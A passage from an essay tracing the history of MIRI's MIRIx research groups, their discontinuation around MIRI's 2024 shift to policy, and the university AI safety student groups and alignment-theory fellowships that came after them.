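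### MIRI's own workshops

By 2019 MIRI had a more direct way to find researchers than funding outside groups' meetings. It ran free workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. Each workshop lasted four and a half days. MIRI held eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops, which it called the best way it knew to turn talented people into productive AI researchers and engineers.

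MIRI and CFAR held the fifth session of their summer fellows programme for mathematicians from 9 to 24 August 2019 in Bodega Bay, California. MIRI (2019) described it as a retreat that would include several days of research alongside MIRI staff. It was more mathematical than the workshops for computer scientists and suited people interested in parts of the embedded agency problem, so it drew on much the same people as a MIRIx group. Participants would practise noticing gaps in their own reasoning, finding good questions and making progress on them, as MIRI had also advised in the guide, but with experienced people in the room to tell them when they went wrong. Applications closed on 31 March, about three weeks after the guide came out.

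The eight workshops and the summer programme totalled 52 days in 2019. They probably took up much of the staff time that MIRI could spend on newcomers. They also did what MIRI had created MIRIx to do, because MIRI could watch people work for days before deciding whether to hire them. MIRI usually learned about the members of a MIRIx group in another city only when somebody wrote in.

MIRI had also wanted the groups to supply people for its main research workshops, but the most recent workshop on MIRI's list took place in July 2018. Anyone could apply to the newer events, including MIRIx participants. In its 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI described its workshops, summer programme and new staff but did not mention MIRIx.

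A lack of money is a less likely explanation for any neglect. If 15 groups had met every month and each had spent $100 per meeting, the total would have been $18,000 a year, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $6.8 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2020. The time of staff who could visit groups or read their proofs was much scarcer.

MIRI did not close the programme at this point, and its homepage still invited visitors to "Run a MIRIx Event" in May 2021 or later. But in the history on its website, MIRI places MIRIx between 2013 and 2018, along with its research workshops and its focus on mathematical foundations. These dates are rough, because MIRIx began in 2014 and the guide appeared in 2019, but they suggest that MIRI came to see the groups as part of an earlier stage of its work.

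### The pandemic and machine learning

The pandemic is a possible cause of decline, since MIRI's advice assumed that people would share a room, a whiteboard and a meal. But this is a guess based on dates, and no organiser's account supports it. A small group could also have continued by video, which the Qualia Research Institute often used for its one-to-one conversations.

Another possible cause is that newcomers to alignment became more interested in machine learning than in logic and decision theory. The evidence for this is equally thin. The Paris meetup had chosen a machine learning topic in January 2019, but one evening doesn't show a trend. MIRI was also competing for the same people, because its new research programme needed programmers. Much of that work was in Haskell, which is popular with people who like abstract mathematics, so it might have appealed to people who enjoyed MIRIx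 groups.

Demski, who posted the guide, had also changed direction within MIRI's mathematical research. The traditional approach to decision theory treats learning and deciding as separate problems. Around December 2018, Demski turned away from it and began to study the two together, as Vanessa Kosoy of the Tel Aviv group was doing. In 2019 Kosoy presented a paper on how a learning agent can avoid irreversible mistakes with a little help from an adviser. A new group that started with MIRI's older papers on decision theory would have been learning an approach that Demski had recently come to doubt. MIRI did not warn readers of this in the guide, though the change would have mattered less to groups that followed its advice to pursue their own questions.

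### The failure of MIRI's research push

MIRI was still expanding at the end of 2019. It had added eight researchers in two years and expected a ninth in February 2020, which would bring the total to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Nate Soares said progress that year had been slower than expected and too much time had gone into clearing up confusions. But Soares felt less confused every week and expected exciting results reasonably soon.

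A MIRI employee wrote in 2025 that the institute's research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The employee described it as an ambitious project for many people, based on a speculative idea that might have been amazing, and still thought it had been the right bet. This was a personal view, and outsiders can't easily judge why the push failed because MIRI had kept most of the research private.

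The MIRIx groups had no access to the private work and could continue with the published mathematics, so the failure did not directly affect them, but it weakened MIRI's reasons for recruiting. By 2022, according to another staff member, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky felt that their past alignment research had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough to become the institute's focus. They thought the earlier research was advancing too slowly given how soon they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They still saw some value in that research, and some people at MIRI were continuing it.

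Discouragement could have been a reason to support more independent groups. The staff member who described the leaders' views hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of different approaches, and that much of the field would then switch to whichever worked best. MIRI had similarly said in the guide that it wanted a field full of explorers. The staff member also thought that most full-time alignment researchers relied on overly optimistic assumptions, which would be another reason to want people who had not learned the subject from them.

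But MIRI was now looking for a narrower range of recruits. It most wanted executives who could run large projects mostly on their own and people who could generate promising new ideas about alignment, who seemed to be rare. The staff member advised people with ideas to post them on LessWrong, where MIRI might offer them a job or put them in touch with a funder. Most others could apply to Redwood Research, an alignment organisation that needed engineers much more than MIRI did. By 2022 a stranger could get MIRI's attention with a good post, whereas in 2014 a MIRIx group had been one of the few ways to do so.

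## The end of MIRIx and the groups that exist now (2024 to 2026)

MIRI posted a notice at the top of its MIRIx web page that it had discontinued the programme as of 2024. MIRI thanked past organisers and participants but gave no reason for the decision. It left the rest of the page up, including an offer to reimburse visitors for workshops, an invitation to apply, and a recommendation of the field guide to anyone who wants tips on running a research group.

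The 15 groups on the final list were more widely spread than the better-documented ones, with groups in Columbus, Fort Collins, Kagoshima, Stockholm, Zagreb and Zurich. The contact listed for Los Angeles is Alex Mennen, so that group may have kept going after its founders went to work for MIRI.

It is unclear when in 2024 the programme ended. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced a new appointment and the departure of a research team but did not mention MIRIx.

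### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI had changed direction by then. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published an update on the strategy it had adopted in 2023. The first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI would use public communication to support that objective, and would probably give research a lower priority than either. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI called communication and policy change its "new top priority".

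Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough, and it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate in 2023, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday.

According to a footnote in the update, MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 and made no effort to expand it. MIRI had funded MIRIx largely to find recruits, so the programme had little left to recruit for. That could be why it closed, but MIRI has not said so.

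The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they grew more pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways.

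Abram Demski, who had posted the guide, also lost a job. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that much of the year's research time had gone into discussions leading to the decision, and then into applying for grants and jobs. Demski asked readers for donations and planned to continue much the same research. Its main question was when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. The difficulty is that the agent has to trust a successor it can't predict in detail. MIRI's Löbian obstacle of 2013 was an early version of this problem.

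Demski also hoped to work more openly, including by holding research calls that anyone could join. Soares had argued in 2018 that privacy helped research, but Demski had the impression that secrecy slowed it significantly by cutting off feedback. Demski had also never been clear on what would happen if the team discovered something good enough in private.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new strategy. Lisa Thiergart argued in another footnote to the update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulation.

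A reader who replied to the update argued more broadly for theory. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The reader compared this to physics, where researchers spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped that assumption and made rapid progress. The reader wanted more people to work on alignment from different starting points, much as MIRI had in the guide.

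The history of science supports this argument less than it seems to, because people remember the sudden successes and forget most of the lone thinkers who got nowhere. Time was also short if MIRI was right about the pace of AI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, or 108 meetings for a new group that met once a month.

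### Student groups at Harvard, MIT and Oxford

Before MIRIx closed, students at several universities had built much larger groups, mainly to help people start careers in AI safety. The Harvard AI Safety Team began in early 2022, after a semester of outreach on threats to human survival. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, its founders emailed people they knew were interested, and nearly all joined. The group soon had more than 15 active members, who met every Monday evening for dinner, reading and discussion.

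That autumn the Harvard students and a new group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), ran an introductory course together. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 sections that met weekly. Nearly all the section leaders had done AI safety research. The Harvard group also opened an office, which its organisers thought led to many more conversations between members. By the end of the reported period, about 60 of the 130 were still attending. The dropout rate was much higher at MIT, where the course started later and had no office.

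The Oxford group was part of an existing student society for AI. It held weekly talks followed by free food, ran reading groups, and offered small research projects that took about five hours a week for eight weeks. A student who ran it for a year later published a list of mistakes. The first was not building the programme around what the organisers enjoyed and did well. The student liked hosting reading groups and informal discussions but found the talks stressful to arrange, and the most engaged members were just as happy to socialise without a talk first.

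#### Reading

The Harvard students read at nearly every meeting, far more often than MIRI recommended, but only for about half of each meeting. They read in silence and had no homework, so everyone was ready for the discussion. They and the MIT students expanded a standard course from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings so that people could do all the reading in the room. The organisers thought people understood the material much better this way.

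The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's experience also supports reading during sessions. The group assigned reading as homework in 2025–26, and many participants didn't do it. Its organisers are considering moving the reading back into the sessions.

These courses also show why MIRI worried that groups would read too much. The Harvard and MIT organisers concluded that they had put too much effort into introductory teaching and too little into activities for experienced members. They paired 20 students with research mentors, but so late in the term that most of them did little research.

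Moving people from reading to research is hard even when organisers try. The organisers at Georgia Tech set up six projects and mentored the teams themselves, but expected only two to produce publishable work. They also encouraged participants to choose a mentor from a list, propose ideas and spend a week or two on a research sprint. No participants continued a project independently afterwards. They were mostly newcomers with degrees to finish, and the projects weren't mainly mathematical, so a group of committed theorists might do better. The result is still discouraging for MIRI's hope that people will become researchers if they begin following their own questions.

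#### Size

The student groups are far larger than MIRI recommended, but they divide people into small sections. The 13 sections at Harvard and MIT had about ten people each. In early 2025, the Oxford group put five to eight people in each section. The Georgia Tech organisers think five or six is best, but suggest starting technical sections with 10 to 12 because about half the participants in theirs stopped coming.

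Running many small sections takes a lot of work. More than a dozen people at Harvard and MIT each spent over ten hours a week organising, the equivalent of at least three full-time jobs. MIRI's advice to start with one or two friends suits people who don't have that many organisers. The founder of the Harvard group thought its early meetings probably wouldn't have worked unless the leaders and a few core members already knew the field.

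#### Selection

MIRI told organisers to trust their instincts about who suited the group. At first, the Harvard students used a more specific test, admitting people who were considering a career in alignment. They thought a group should apply a similar standard even if that meant starting with about five people, because everyone needed to take the subject seriously. But they also recruited through friends, so they still risked choosing people like themselves.

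By 2026, MAIA required applicants for membership to have completed its introductory course or have equivalent experience, according to its *Get Involved*. The application took about an hour and included technical questions, and the executive board considered each applicant. This gives the board more evidence than an impression from one or two meetings would, although mistakes are still likely. The Georgia Tech organisers describe their selection as noisy and believe they turned away several excellent applicants for lack of places.

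#### Succession

MIRI warned university groups to have younger students ready to take over. At Oxford, few members wanted to lead, because the group had attracted people who liked technical research and thought research had higher status than organising. The former organiser, a student who was already busy, took the job mainly because it seemed that nobody else would. The next handover went well, but the former organiser put that down to luck and wished the group had started looking for future organisers on its first day.

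The student also kept most of the previous year's plan, assuming that cleverer people had already worked out what to do. MIRI had warned researchers against this kind of deference, which seems to be a danger for organisers too. The group's founders had published detailed advice in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, but later withdrew the full document because their thinking had changed significantly.

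Georgia Tech has a more deliberate system. Prospective organisers do a two-week trial, and new organisers have regular one-to-one meetings with someone experienced. MIRI's advice to gradually give members more responsibility has a similar purpose, but the trial also shows whether a candidate answers messages and finishes dull tasks.

### The student groups in 2026

All three student groups have lasted long enough to replace many of their original members. The Oxford group became independent in summer 2024 as the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), according to its *About Us*. In early 2026 its committee included a programme manager, and a student who had helped run the group the year before stayed on as an adviser. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* advertised a two-week course for June and July 2026, in which participants would build a small language model and replicate published research.

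The Harvard group now calls itself AISST. It still runs an eight-week introductory course, and it invited applications to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* for spring 2026. In past semesters, it has accepted about half of more than a hundred applicants.

MAIA had more than 300 active members in 2026 and counted 43 papers by members and alumni, though alumni may have written some of them after leaving. It has a faculty adviser and an office that members can use at any hour. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, helps fund it. Its recent guests include Soares.

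These groups teach much more machine learning than agent foundations. AISST expects applicants to know the basics of neural networks, while members of MIRIx groups needed to know logic and probability. All three student groups are in places where MIRI listed a MIRIx group (Harvard and MIT are both in Cambridge, Massachusetts), but they began independently of the MIRIx groups.

### Where people study alignment theory now

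People who want to do mathematical research on alignment can now learn it from specialists in more places. The University of Sydney hosted a six-week programme for mathematicians from 3 November to 12 December 2025. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way into the subject. Marcus Hutter lectured on AIXI, and Cole Wyeth lectured on reflective oracles.

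Vanessa Kosoy, one of the contacts for the Tel Aviv MIRIx group, gave seven of the talks. One was about agents whose list of possible worlds leaves out the real one, a problem AIXI also has. Almost any real agent has it too, because the world is too complicated to model completely.

Kosoy's approach uses imprecise probability, where a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. Suppose an agent knows that a shop closes on Sundays but can't predict the weather. Its hypothesis can be that the shop closes on Sundays and the weather does anything. The real world fits this hypothesis, even though the agent has no model of the weather. To make decisions, the agent can assume the worst case its hypothesis allows. If a bet pays $10 and the chance of winning is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent values the bet at $3.

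Other programmes are shorter or include more supervision. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs conferences and courses. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* lists logical induction among the topics of a small conference at Carnegie Mellon University. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, organised a residency with Iliad. Dovetail is an agent foundations research group. The table shows what these groups planned for 2026.

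| Programme | Place and dates | Format | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | London, 5 January to 13 February | Full-time research with mentors | $6,000 to $15,000 |
| Iliad conference on agent foundations | Pittsburgh, 2 to 6 March | About 35 people | Not stated |
| Dovetail fellowship | Mostly remote, 10 weeks, starting by 1 June | 4 to 6 people with two leaders | £30 an hour |
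| Iliad general theory conference | Berkeley, 3 to 7 August | 150 to 200 people, who can lead their own sessions | Free entry; travel help for those who need it |
| Iliad course | Berkeley, 10 to 28 August | Taught introduction to technical alignment | $5,000 for travel and housing |

Universities are also beginning to teach the subject. The Fields Academy in Toronto has a graduate course in mathematics for AI safety in 2026–27, in which students are meant to develop their own research project.

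Dovetail's fellowship is the closest of these to a MIRIx group. Its members look for useful definitions, try to prove theorems about them and read papers together, and they don't run machine learning experiments. But they also meet two to five times a week and have regular one-to-one meetings with the leaders. Dovetail finds that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how it relates to the research problems, and that big results usually take longer than the ten-week fellowship. At Dovetail's pace, a group that meets once a month would need years just to reach the research problems, though MIRI's claim that people can make progress in an afternoon may still be true of small steps.

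MIRI now pays people to do supervised research, though on a different subject. In *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (2025), Brewer and Barnett described an eight-week programme for 2026 on how governments could monitor and halt AI development. One possible project was to find out which signals from a computer chip reveal that someone is using it to train an AI system, even if they are trying to hide it. Fellows would spend a week choosing a project from a list or designing their own, then seven weeks working on it with guidance from MIRI's staff. Most of the work would be remote, after a first week together in Berkeley.

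Finding full-time employees was one of the fellowship's main goals, as it had been for MIRIx. But Brewer and Barnett offered $1,200 a week for 40 hours' work, so each fellow would receive $9,600 for 320 hours of research over eight weeks. Someone in a MIRIx group that met for four hours a month would need almost seven years to put in as much time. Two stipends would cost more than a year of monthly $100 meetings for all 15 groups on MIRI's list.

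MIRI would learn much more about each fellow than it could from an occasional workshop report, and the fellows would have someone to tell them when they were going wrong. But fellowships of this kind are only open to people who pass a selection process and can set aside weeks at a time. Dovetail also required its 2026 fellows to live in the UK. MIRI no longer pays for meals, but people with full-time jobs who can spare one Saturday a month are otherwise in much the same position as the readers it had in mind in 2019.
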